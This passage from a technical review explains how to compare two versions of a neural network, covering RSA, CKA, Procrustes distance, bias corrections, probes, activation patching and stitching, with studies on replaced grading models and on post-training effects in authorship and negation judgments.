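Two versions can share the same concepts but arrange them differently. For example, violence might lie close to intent to harm in one version and close to fiction in the next. The usual way to check for this is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It compares the distances between concepts in one version with the distances between the same concepts in the other, so it works even if the versions use different coordinates or have activations of different lengths.

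### Comparing two tables of distances

RSA takes three steps.

1. Choose a set of concepts or inputs and record one activation for each in both versions, at the same layer. For a concept, this can be the average activation over examples of it.
2. In each version, compute the distance between every pair. A common choice is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
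3. Correlate the two lists of distances. Spearman's correlation compares only their ranks. It is 1 if the distances have the same order in both versions and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose a chatbot has four concepts and therefore six distances. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Distance in version 1 | Rank | Distance in version 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, intent to harm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
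| Illegality, intent to harm | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Violence, illegality | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Violence, fiction | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Illegality, fiction | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Intent to harm, fiction | 0.7 | 6 | 0.7 | 6 |

Two ranks changed, by three places each. If m is the number of distances and d is the change in each rank, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (9 + 9) / (6 × 35) = 0.49.

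The distances that changed are those from violence to intent to harm and from violence to fiction. The distances among the other three concepts are the same as before, so the simplest explanation is that only violence moved. If the chatbot's refusals depend on intent to harm, violent fiction may now trigger fewer of them. The tables are worth keeping because the correlation alone doesn't show this shift.

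Six distances are also far too few to rule out chance. Of the 720 possible orderings of six items, 128 would score at least 0.49 against the original order. Fifty concepts give 1,225 distances, although these aren't independent, because each concept appears in 49 of them.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because two samples of text from the same version never give exactly the same distances. One way to get this baseline is to split each concept's examples in half, build a table of distances from each half in the old version, and correlate the two tables. If their correlation is 0.95, a correlation of 0.94 between versions is not evidence that the arrangement changed.

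### CKA and Procrustes distance

Two other measures are common. Put the activations of n inputs into the rows of a matrix, X for the old version and Y for the new one, and subtract the average activation from each. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare fine-tuning checkpoints with the pre-trained model. CKA is closer to RSA than it looks. The matrix XXᵀ lists the similarity of every pair of inputs in the old version, YYᵀ does the same for the new one, and CKA equals the cosine between these two tables.

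Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation (or reflection) Q that brings the old activations as close as possible to the new ones, and measures what is left over:

distance(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance between two versions is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and the rows of X and Y are the two versions' vectors for the same concepts. Its square equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The Q that gives this minimum can also convert a probe trained on one version for use on the other.

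The measures respond to different changes.

| Change to every activation | RSA with cosine distance | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Doubling in length | No effect | No effect | Changes |
| Adding the same vector | Changes | No effect | No effect |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Changes | Changes | Changes |

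Many researchers scale both sets of activations to the same overall size before computing Procrustes distance, which removes its sensitivity to length.

CKA does not change when activations are rotated, which makes it useful for checking whether concepts have kept their arrangement. It can mislead someone checking whether a frozen probe still works, because the probe can fail completely even when CKA is exactly 1. CKA also does not change when all activations are scaled by the same factor. If they double, a probe without an offset still ranks requests in the same order, but an alarm that sounds above a fixed score will sound much more often.

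Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a way to interpret these scores. They fit a map in each direction between two sets of activations, measure the share of variance each map reproduces, and keep the lower figure. They first allow only rotations, then rotations with rescaling, then any linear map with an offset. The similarity score rises at each step, so it always depends on which maps are allowed. Among fully connected image classifiers, CKA and RSA both closely tracked the score for rotation with rescaling (R² = 0.937 and 0.912, respectively).

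CKA depends on squared variances, so the directions with the most variance have a disproportionate influence on it. In a test on synthetic data in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), removing the direction with the most variance from a set of activations lowered CKA with the original from 1 to 0.27. The variances in that test fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so that direction has about 61 per cent of the total variance but about 92 per cent of the sum of squared variances.

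At the layer of Qwen 2.5 7B where one direction holds nearly all the variance, CKA would still exceed 0.999 if an update scrambled every other direction. It is safer to compute CKA again with the dominant direction removed, or to use average activations for chosen concepts instead of arbitrary text.

### When there are too few inputs

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that uncorrected CKA approaches 1, even for random, unrelated matrices, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. For n inputs of pure noise, equally strong in each of p dimensions, it is about p / (p + n). Two unrelated sets of 200 activations with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.95, while sets of 20,000 would score about 0.17. Real activations are less evenly spread across dimensions than noise, so the upward bias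 is usually smaller.

The error comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which contain each input's similarity to itself. In a high-dimensional space, random activations are almost at right angles to one another, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The tables therefore look alike even though the inputs are arranged in unrelated ways.

The correction removes the diagonals. If K and L are the two tables with zeros on the diagonal, k and l are their row sums, and k̄ and l̄ are the totals of all their entries, the corrected overlap is

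H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + k̄ l̄ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and the corrected CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). In the four-concept example, taking each concept's activation to have length 1, the uncorrected CKA is 0.84 and the corrected one is 0.50. Four items are too few for either figure to be reliable, but the size of the gap is a warning against comparing a corrected score in one study with an uncorrected one in another.

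To test whether the correction has worked, a researcher can shuffle the data so that each old activation is paired with the new activation for a different input. The corrected score should then be close to zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports corrected values of at most 0.00054 in such a test, with 25,000 inputs. Shuffling can also replace the correction. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffled pairs to find the score unrelated activations would get, then adjusts the real score accordingly. For CKA, the result closely matches the formula above, and the procedure also works for measures that have no correction formula.

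*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no method of estimating CKA or squared Procrustes distance from a sample can be unbiased in all cases. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), CKA is too low, rather than too high, if the researcher records only some of the neurons and corrects only for the number of inputs. By the paper's approximation, two perfectly matching versions would score about 0.5 if 100 neurons were sampled from activations that effectively vary in 100 dimensions. A researcher who keeps a random subset of neurons to save storage could mistake this low score for drift.

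### A score that depends on the coordinates

Raju's measure, Shesha, is meant to capture what rotation-insensitive measures miss. It randomly splits an activation's coordinates into two halves, computes a table of cosine distances from each half, and takes the Spearman correlation between the two tables. The score is the average correlation over 30 random splits. A high score means that either half of the coordinates gives roughly the same arrangement.

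Rotating the activations can change this score drastically. Raju rotated one set of activations so that each coordinate lined up with one of the main directions in which the activations varied. The score fell from 0.903 to almost zero, while CKA between the original and rotated activations was 1.000.

Feature-split Shesha is calculated for one version at a time, so two versions with the same score may have entirely different arrangements. The score is most relevant to researchers who work with only some of a model's coordinates. Raju trained linear probes on random halves of the activations of 170 vision models. On five of six datasets, probe accuracy varied less from one half to another in models with higher scores, after controlling for how well each model suited the task. The score is a poor guide to a model's overall usefulness. Between the large versions of the vision models DINOv2 and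 DINOv3, it rose from 0.339 to 0.730 on one dataset, while an estimate of how well the models transfer to new tasks hardly changed (1.102 and 1.089).

In a second paper, Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, nearly all consisting of a base model and its chat version. Each model read four sets of 50 prompts, and Raju averaged its final-layer activations over each prompt. The drift score was the one that the software guide, Shesha's *Drift Metrics*, recommends for comparing two versions:

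drift = 1 − Spearman correlation between the two distance tables.

Drift averaged 25.1 per cent, while 1 minus the corrected CKA averaged 12.9 per cent. Some pairs show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Pair | Drift in distance tables | 1 − CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Falcon-7B and its chat version | 34.1% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
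| Qwen2-7B and its chat version | 15.6% | 8.6% | 17.5% |
| Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Llama and Falcon changed equally by CKA, but Falcon changed almost four times as much by the drift score. Raju attributes such gaps to CKA's insensitivity to rotation. That can't be the explanation, because the drift score is ordinary RSA on complete distance tables, and rotation doesn't change those either. Rotation would change only the feature-split score, which Raju didn't use for this comparison. A likelier reason is that the drift score uses ranks, which give every pair of prompts the same influence, whereas a few large directions can dominate CKA. A shift common to all activations also affects cosine distances, but CKA removes it. The two measures have different scales, so a drift of 25 per cent on one and 13 per cent on the other doesn't mean that one is twice as sensitive.

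The Pythia pair consists of two models trained separately, one of them on data with the duplicates removed, rather than a base model and its chat version. Even so, it shows less drift than almost all the chat versions. The format of the prompts may be part of the reason. Raju added a chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, whenever a model came with one. A base model without a template and a chat model with one therefore read different text, and the drift includes the effect of that difference.

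Raju also counts false alarms, cases where a measure signals drift although accuracy has fallen by less than 1 per cent. For small changes added to the weights, the paper's text gives false-alarm rates of 44 per cent for Procrustes distance and 7.3 per cent for both Shesha and CKA, while a figure gives 38.7 per cent for Procrustes and 6.5 per cent for Shesha. The Procrustes rate is about six times the Shesha rate in both cases, but this ratio depends on the threshold set for each measure. Across all thresholds, the measures performed almost equally well. The probability of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Anyone who monitors updates with one of these scores should set its threshold using updates already known to be harmless, rather than use a fixed 5 per cent.

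### Separating changes in the data from changes in the model

The problem with the templates is a general one, because new text and new weights can both move the activations. Write A(version, text) for the activations that a version produces on some text. The total change then has two parts:

- the data part, from A(old, old text) to A(old, new text)
- the model part, from A(old, new text) to A(new, new text)

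Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the weights by running the base model on conversations before switching to the chat model. Separating them in Raju's comparison would also require measuring the base model on prompts with the template. The sizes of the two effects can depend on whether the text or the weights change first, if the update affects some texts more than others.

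This approach requires running the old version on the new text, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version and only logs remain. *Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, proposes a way to estimate the two parts without activations for the same inputs before and after the update. It treats the part of the model that produces the activations as one variable in a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables influence which others. The method estimates how the activations would change if only the data or only the model changed. The paper also derives bounds that connect the drift to performance.

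The estimate depends on an assumption called relative identifiability. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If an update swapped the activations of two concepts that are equally common and equally spread out, the activations as a whole would look the same as before, and only a comparison on the same inputs would reveal the swap. When both versions are still available, running them on the same text is simpler and safer.

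### Following one concept at a time

A single score for all concepts can hide a large change in one of them. *Capsule Lens*, whose axis drift and span change were described earlier, fits a simple shape to each concept separately. It scales each of the concept's activations to length 1 and averages them to get the direction of the axis. The span is the largest cosine distance from the axis to any activation. It also records the smallest and largest activation lengths before scaling.

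*Capsule Lens* reports three training runs. When the researchers trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch, the axes turned at every depth they examined, and the spans in the last block shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28. Reinforcement learning on visual questions changed Qwen2-VL much less. Nearly all the axis drift was in the final layer, where it reached about 0.026, an angle of roughly 13 degrees. The third run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on 500 school mathematics problems and followed 18 mathematical concepts at five layers. Accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent. Most concepts hardly changed, but the span of "minute", the unit of time, fell from 0.711 to 0.594 at layer 27 while its axis stayed fairly stable.

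These numbers are less specific to the concepts than they seem. The paper tests each shape on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and measures what share of the examples inside the shape have the concept. Chance is 50 per cent. For visual concepts in Qwen2-VL's language layers, the share was 50.7 per cent, so the shape for "dog" would contain other images about as often as images of dogs. Its axis probably reflects what all the images have in common, and its drift may be a movement of the whole set. The share for mathematical concepts was higher, at 60.7 per cent.

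The span has a different weakness. A single unusual example determines it, so the change in "minute" could come from one sentence. The paper's span curve, which gives the share of examples within each distance of the axis, would show whether most examples had moved closer together.

Subtracting the average activation of all concepts before fitting the axes would help with the first problem. One can test the relations among concepts by computing the cosine between every pair of axes in each version and comparing the two tables of cosines.

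### Identical activations, different judgments

Every measure so far takes only activations as input. In the invented two-concept chatbot, an update that changed only the readout weights reversed two of the four decisions but left the activations the same. Between the two versions, RSA and CKA would be exactly 1, Procrustes distance would be 0, the Shesha scores would be equal and no axis would have moved. Using more concepts, more inputs or a better correction for bias would not help these measures detect the change.

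In a real model, it helps to compare several layers. If an update changes how layer 15 processes its input, the activations from layer 15 onwards will usually differ. But the difference may lie along one direction with little variance, so CKA could stay close to 1 even if that direction determines whether the model refuses.

The arrangement can change while the judgments stay the same in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* altered the activations of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that the activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class did not change for any image in the training set.

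For networks with two linear layers, the paper also identifies when RSA does reflect what the network computes. If training keeps either the activations and readout weights or both sets of weights as small as possible, the task completely determines the table of similarities. Minimising the activations and readout weights also gives the solution that best withstands random noise in the weights. Ordinary training tends to favour small weights, which may be why the arrangement of concepts often carries information about behaviour, but an update need not preserve this tendency.

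Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similar activations are sufficient, though not necessary, for similar function. This seems to contradict the points above because they define function differently. They count two sets of activations as functionally similar if a newly trained connecting layer lets one replace the other with little loss of accuracy. This tests whether the same information is available, as it is in the two versions of the chatbot, but not whether the new version's own readout uses that information as the old one did. In their experiments with 58 image classifiers, nearly identical activations almost always passed the test, and many dissimilar ones passed too.

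### Do the scores predict changes in behaviour?

The highest correlations come from a test of artificial damage, in which Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and trained classifiers on the results to recognise positive and negative film reviews. The classifiers' loss of accuracy correlated at 0.927 with Shesha's drift score, 0.937 with CKA and 0.935 with Procrustes distance. For 15 language models, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.92. Almost any reasonable measure would do well here, because more noise both moves the activations further and destroys more information. Raju also trained the classifiers afresh, so the test doesn't cover changes in a model's own judgments.

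*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tested undamaged models under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Across 17 models, those whose CKA scores changed more deeply in the network also gave more varied answers. The correlation was 0.761, or 0.645 when prompts that only asked for a particular format were excluded. This is good evidence that CKA can reflect something about behaviour, but the study varied the instructions and kept the weights fixed.

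Results for actual updates are weaker. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared the original Llama-3-8B with versions that had undergone different kinds of post-training. Versions whose final-layer CKA had fallen more tended to have a lower loss in further training but to predict held-out text less well. Both correlations were below 0.4 in size, so CKA accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in rank. Because the two effects are weak and point in opposite directions, a developer can't tell from a large change in CKA whether an update made the model better or worse.

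CKA may still help locate a change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest difference between a model and its fine-tuned version at the third-to-last layer. The pattern across layers was nearly the same for paraphrased prompts and for repeated fine-tuning with different seeds (r = 0.99 in both cases). The paper treats that layer only as a candidate location, because a layer can change a lot without causing the change in behaviour.

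Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that contributed most to the task. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how much its attention patterns had changed and estimated how much its connections contributed to the task in the fine-tuned model. They also compared activations, which changed most in the last layers for every model and task, though the important connections were often elsewhere.

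This is strong evidence against using the size of a change to decide which layers matter. It is weaker evidence about whether similarity scores predict functional change, because Li and colleagues measured how important each layer was after fine-tuning, not how much its importance had changed. A layer can be important both before and after fine-tuning without changing much.

Similarity can also fall a lot while performance stays level. In Raju's first paper, image classifiers trained with slightly different settings had test accuracies between 77.0 and 78.1 per cent on one dataset, but their CKA with the standard version was only about 0.77. The smallest change in settings already lowered it that far, and larger changes hardly lowered it further, so most of the difference probably arises in any two training runs that diverge early. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same answers on each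 image.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more direct result for language models. The researchers trained models to have low CKA with one another, hoping that the models would work differently. Training lowered CKA, but the models' outputs remained very similar, as did the gradients of their prediction loss at the layers compared. Ordinary updates don't train against CKA, so they are unlikely to produce such an extreme gap between CKA and behavior. But a developer who added a similarity score to the training objective could no longer rely on that score as a check.

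A better test for this purpose would use many real updates to one model. For each update, researchers would measure how the distances among a few dozen chosen concepts had changed, and separately count how many judgments involving those concepts had reversed. None of these studies does both, so there is no basis yet for a cut-off such as "above 0.95, the old explanation still holds".

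## Testing whether a judgment draws on its concepts in the same way

Similar activations don't guarantee similar judgments, so the next step is to compare the judgments themselves. In the simplest test, which uses only outputs, both versions score the same items and the researcher looks for a single correction curve that turns the old scores into the new ones. If such a curve exists, the update may have changed only the scale. Otherwise, the versions rank some items differently, and the researcher has to look inside the model to find out why.

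### Changes that recalibration cannot repair

Take the formula from Zhang and Yang, s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b), with criteria z, weights w, offset b and increasing function g. Suppose the update multiplies all the weights by the same positive number c. The old score then determines the old weighted sum, and through it the new score:

s(new) = g(new)( c × [g(old)⁻¹(s(old)) − b(old)] + b(new) )

Everything on the right-hand side except the old score is fixed, and every step preserves order. So one curve converts all the old scores, and the items stay in the same order.

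This stops working when w changes direction, because some mixture of criteria, u, then raises the new score without affecting the old one. If the old version ranks item A above item B, subtracting a large enough amount of u from A makes the new version rank A below B, while the old version still ranks it above. Adding that amount instead makes both versions rank A above B. An increasing curve gets the first pair wrong and a decreasing curve gets the second wrong, so no curve can repair both. The proof assumes that the items are varied enough to include such pairs. It allows one exception: if the weights all flip sign, a decreasing curve repairs everything.

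The invented chatbot's weights changed from (0.9, 0.1) in version 1 to (0.2, 0.8) in version 2. If its two concepts can take values between 0 and 1, requests at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) both score 0.9 in version 1, but score 0.2 and 0.9 in version 2. Someone who knows only the old scores can't work out which request gets which new score.

But reversed pairs can have other causes. The new version may assess the criteria differently, which changes z rather than w. Random variation also reverses pairs when the same version scores the same items twice, so the comparison needs a baseline from repeated scoring.

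### Three replacements of a grading model

Zhang and Yang collected such baselines for three models that graded machine-learning research proposals. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Replacement | Change in mean score | τ, old version twice | τ, new version twice | τ, old against new |
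|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be zero) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Agreement between versions was below both baselines in all three cases, though only slightly for Qwen. The paper also reports how much of the top 30 per cent of proposals changed, but it gives the range as 37 to 59 per cent in one place and 34 to 52 per cent in another, so the rank correlations are safer to use.

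Gemma is the clearest case of reordering. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did and strong proposals 0.43 higher. Stretching the scale would also lower low scores and raise high ones, so this change of sign doesn't establish reordering by itself, although Zhang and Yang argue that no global severity correction can represent it. Better evidence is that a straight-line correction fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8 per cent of the variation across proposals in the gap between versions. Two measurements of Gemma's gap correlated at 0.81, so most of this variation is real. In Qwen they correlated at only 0.25, so most of the variation the line left unexplained was probably noise.

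Mistral's new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, as if g had become nearly flat, but its written justifications still differed between proposals. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, the number of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones by 0.55 standard deviations, more than its predecessor had managed. The model could still distinguish the proposals but failed to convert that information into a score. On code reviews, the same version's scores varied normally, so testing it on only one task would have been misleading about the other.

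Differences in factual knowledge between versions did not cause the gaps. Giving Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal changed the gap between old and new versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format changed it at least as much.

It is harder to tell whether the weights or the assessments changed. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' justifications for proposals whose score changed by at least one point. The versions gave substantially the same assessment in 46 per cent of these cases for Qwen, 19 per cent for Gemma and 16 per cent for Mistral. In most of the other cases, they cited different defects. Nobody checked this coding by hand, but it suggests that much of Gemma's reordering came from new assessments, not only new weights.

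### Probes, patching and stitching between versions

The internal tests use the fact that attention in a language model lets each position in the prompt draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The model's answer comes from the last position. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, an update can change what the model computes at the text's positions, at later positions, or both.

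Researchers train two probes for the concept on each version, one on activations from the text and one on activations from the last position, where the model produces its answer. They then apply each probe to the other version, after adjusting for differences in the average and spread of the activations. The transfer deficit is how much less accurate the transferred probe is than one trained on the version being tested. A small deficit at the text and a large one at the last position suggest that the model still represents the text as before but processes it differently to reach an answer. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can use information that the model ignores.

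**Activation patching.** This tests directly whether a difference in activations matters.

1. Run one version, the donor, on the prompt and store its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt. At selected positions, replace its activations after that layer with the donor's, and let it finish with its own weights.
3. Calculate how much of the difference between the versions the patch transferred:

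 share = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it transferred the whole difference. The researcher repeats the measurement for other layers and sets of positions.

A stitched model takes its lower layers from one version and its upper layers from the other. For a single answer, this is the same as patching every position at the layer where the two parts meet, so stitching and patching don't independently confirm each other.

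Both interventions require the versions to share coordinates. Fine-tuned versions usually do, at least roughly, but if the update rotated the residual stream, the donor's activations would be meaningless in the recipient. A useful check is whether the hybrid still writes fluent text and behaves normally on a judgment the update did not change.

### Six models that judge who wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used all three tests on open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The study compared six base models from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families with their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Both versions received the same prompt, and the score was the log-probability of "AI" minus that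 of "human" as the answer.

To measure how well the scores separate the two classes, Laubrock uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and let z convert a probability into units of the normal distribution. Then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

A d′ of 0 is chance. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of −1 to an AUC of 0.24, where the model usually scores human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Because d′ depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if the model becomes more likely to answer "human" for every text, or if a researcher recalibrates the scores with an increasing function. If d′ falls on the same texts, the order of the scores must have changed for some pairs of human and AI texts.

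Probes placed two thirds of the way through the network separated the classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance and sometimes clearly below it. Post-training lowered the d′ of these answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six models (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model at chance, a fall of that size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.40. The largest fall was in Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68. That model ordered about 88 per cent of pairs correctly before post-training and about 68 per cent afterwards.

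The fall was small in OLMo 2 (0.10) and OLMo 3 (0.06). The average fall over three wordings of the prompt was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every wording, so the average is more reliable than the individual cases. Users might not notice these changes, since in 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, and the changes were in how strongly they favoured that answer.

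The probes also don't show that the models have a general concept of AI authorship. A classifier using only word frequencies did better on the chats, with a d′ of 1.73. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper segments tended to label the chats backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5. The models seem to represent many cues, some of which mark AI writing in one kind of text and human writing in another. A model that scores below chance may therefore be applying cues that fit other texts, rather than reversing a correct authorship signal.

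Developers had released intermediate checkpoints for some of the models, so Laubrock could see when the change happened. On the textbook summaries, it happened during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At that stage, the d′ of OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and that of Apertus from 0.43 to −0.04. Later stages added little to the change. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but the post-trained versions still did worse than the base models in all five comparisons. Not having been told what to look for therefore explains some of the models' errors, but not the loss from post-training.

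Post-training also changed how much weight the models gave to a statement of what share of the texts came from an AI. Laubrock told them in some cases that the share was 20 per cent and in others that it was 80 per cent. An ideal judge would shift the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two statements. The base models shifted theirs by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores to everything. Relative to the spread of each model's own scores, the statement gained weight in five models. With another wording, which Laubrock tried on three models, it gained weight in only one.

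### Where in the network the authorship judgment changed

In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the activations for the textbook summaries were arranged almost identically before and after post-training, with a CKA of 0.97 to 0.999. At the position that produces the answer, CKA ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85. Laubrock did not correct these figures for bias, and with 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions even unrelated noise would score about 0.94, so the high values are weak evidence of similarity. The difference between the summaries and the answer position is more informative, but it was less clear in the Gemma models, where the activations for the texts also changed noticeably.

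Probe transfer gave similar results. The deficit averaged no more than 0.15 d′ at any depth at the text, but reached 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the network. The chats are the fairest test, because many probes for the newspaper and textbook texts already had the highest measurable score, which could hide a small loss. In the chats, the largest deficit at the text was 0.16. Newly trained probes at the last position also became less accurate on at least one set of texts in four of the six models, so some information no longer reached the answer as clearly as before.

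For OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, Laubrock then built hybrids of the base version and the version after supervised fine-tuning. These are the d′ values for the textbook summaries.

| Version or hybrid | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base lower layers (8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2), fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned lower layers (8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2), base layers above | −0.50 | −0.48 |
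| Fine-tuned, with base activations after the text at layer 16 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base, with fine-tuned activations after the text at layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

The lower layers were enough to restore or destroy the base model's performance. If post-training had changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would have determined the result. For the chats, the base model's early layers again removed the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect took the first 16 fine-tuned layers rather than the first eight.

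Patching traced the difference to the part of the prompt after the text. At layer 16, exchanging the activations there transferred the whole difference, while exchanging those at the text had almost no effect in either model. The same was true from layer 14 onwards. Most of the effect came from the cue "Answer:" and the last position, rather than from the words of the question.

The lower layers fit this account less well. In OLMo 2, the activations at the text had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, they transferred 22 to 46 per cent of the difference into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and 30 to 64 per cent in the other direction at layers 4 to 12. In both models, the instructions before the text also carried part of the difference. So for Apertus it isn't true that post-training changed only the readout and left the text's representation alone. Even the results at layer 16 don't show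 where the difference arose, because by that depth attention has already carried information from the text to later positions.

Some hybrids also scored outside the range of their two source versions. An Apertus hybrid with one fine-tuned layer beneath 31 base layers had a d′ of 0.73, better than either version. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same versions on whether a statement of fact is true, a judgment that post-training had barely changed. These hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the range of their source versions. This rules out general damage from stitching, but the models were far from chance on the factual statements and close to it on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder many pairs. Laubrock did not run a fair control, which would use a judgment near chance that post-training left unchanged.

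### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe at the last position separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, but the models' answers were often much worse.

| Model | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
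| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The highest measurable value is 4.54. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models put only 18 to 32 per cent of their probability on the two answer words.

A second probe suggests that the weaker base models were responding to whether a city and country belong together and ignoring negation. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it got them backwards (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). After supervised fine-tuning of the models, d′ was positive in both (0.69 and 3.05). This could mean that the directions for the truth of plain and negated statements had moved closer together, which would be a rearrangement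 of concepts. But the probe used the last position, where the model is already preparing its answer, so it may only have picked up the improved answer.

Patching showed that similar improvements came from different changes. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned version's activations at the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, even though all the layers above were the base model's. The figure was 75 per cent when the statement came before the question, so that the model could not yet know the task. Fine-tuning had thus changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, and the old upper layers could already use the new representation correctly. In Apertus, the activations at the statement transferred at most 23 per cent, and the main change appeared at the positions after it. The activations at the statement transferred 45 per cent in the 12B Gemma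 model and 19 per cent in the 4B model. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network onwards.

### Changing the readout on purpose

Laubrock searched the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge who wrote a text. A search of a sample of Apertus's data gave a similar result. These results fit the idea that post-training improves the kinds of judgment it includes examples of, but the searches covered only two models and could have missed requests with unusual wording.

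Laubrock tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of whether news articles were written by people or AI. Some runs used correct labels for the judgments, others used random labels, and a third set used only the conversations.

| Texts judged afterwards | d′, correct labels | d′, random labels | d′, no added judgments |
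|---|---|---|---|
| News articles withheld from training | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Local newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
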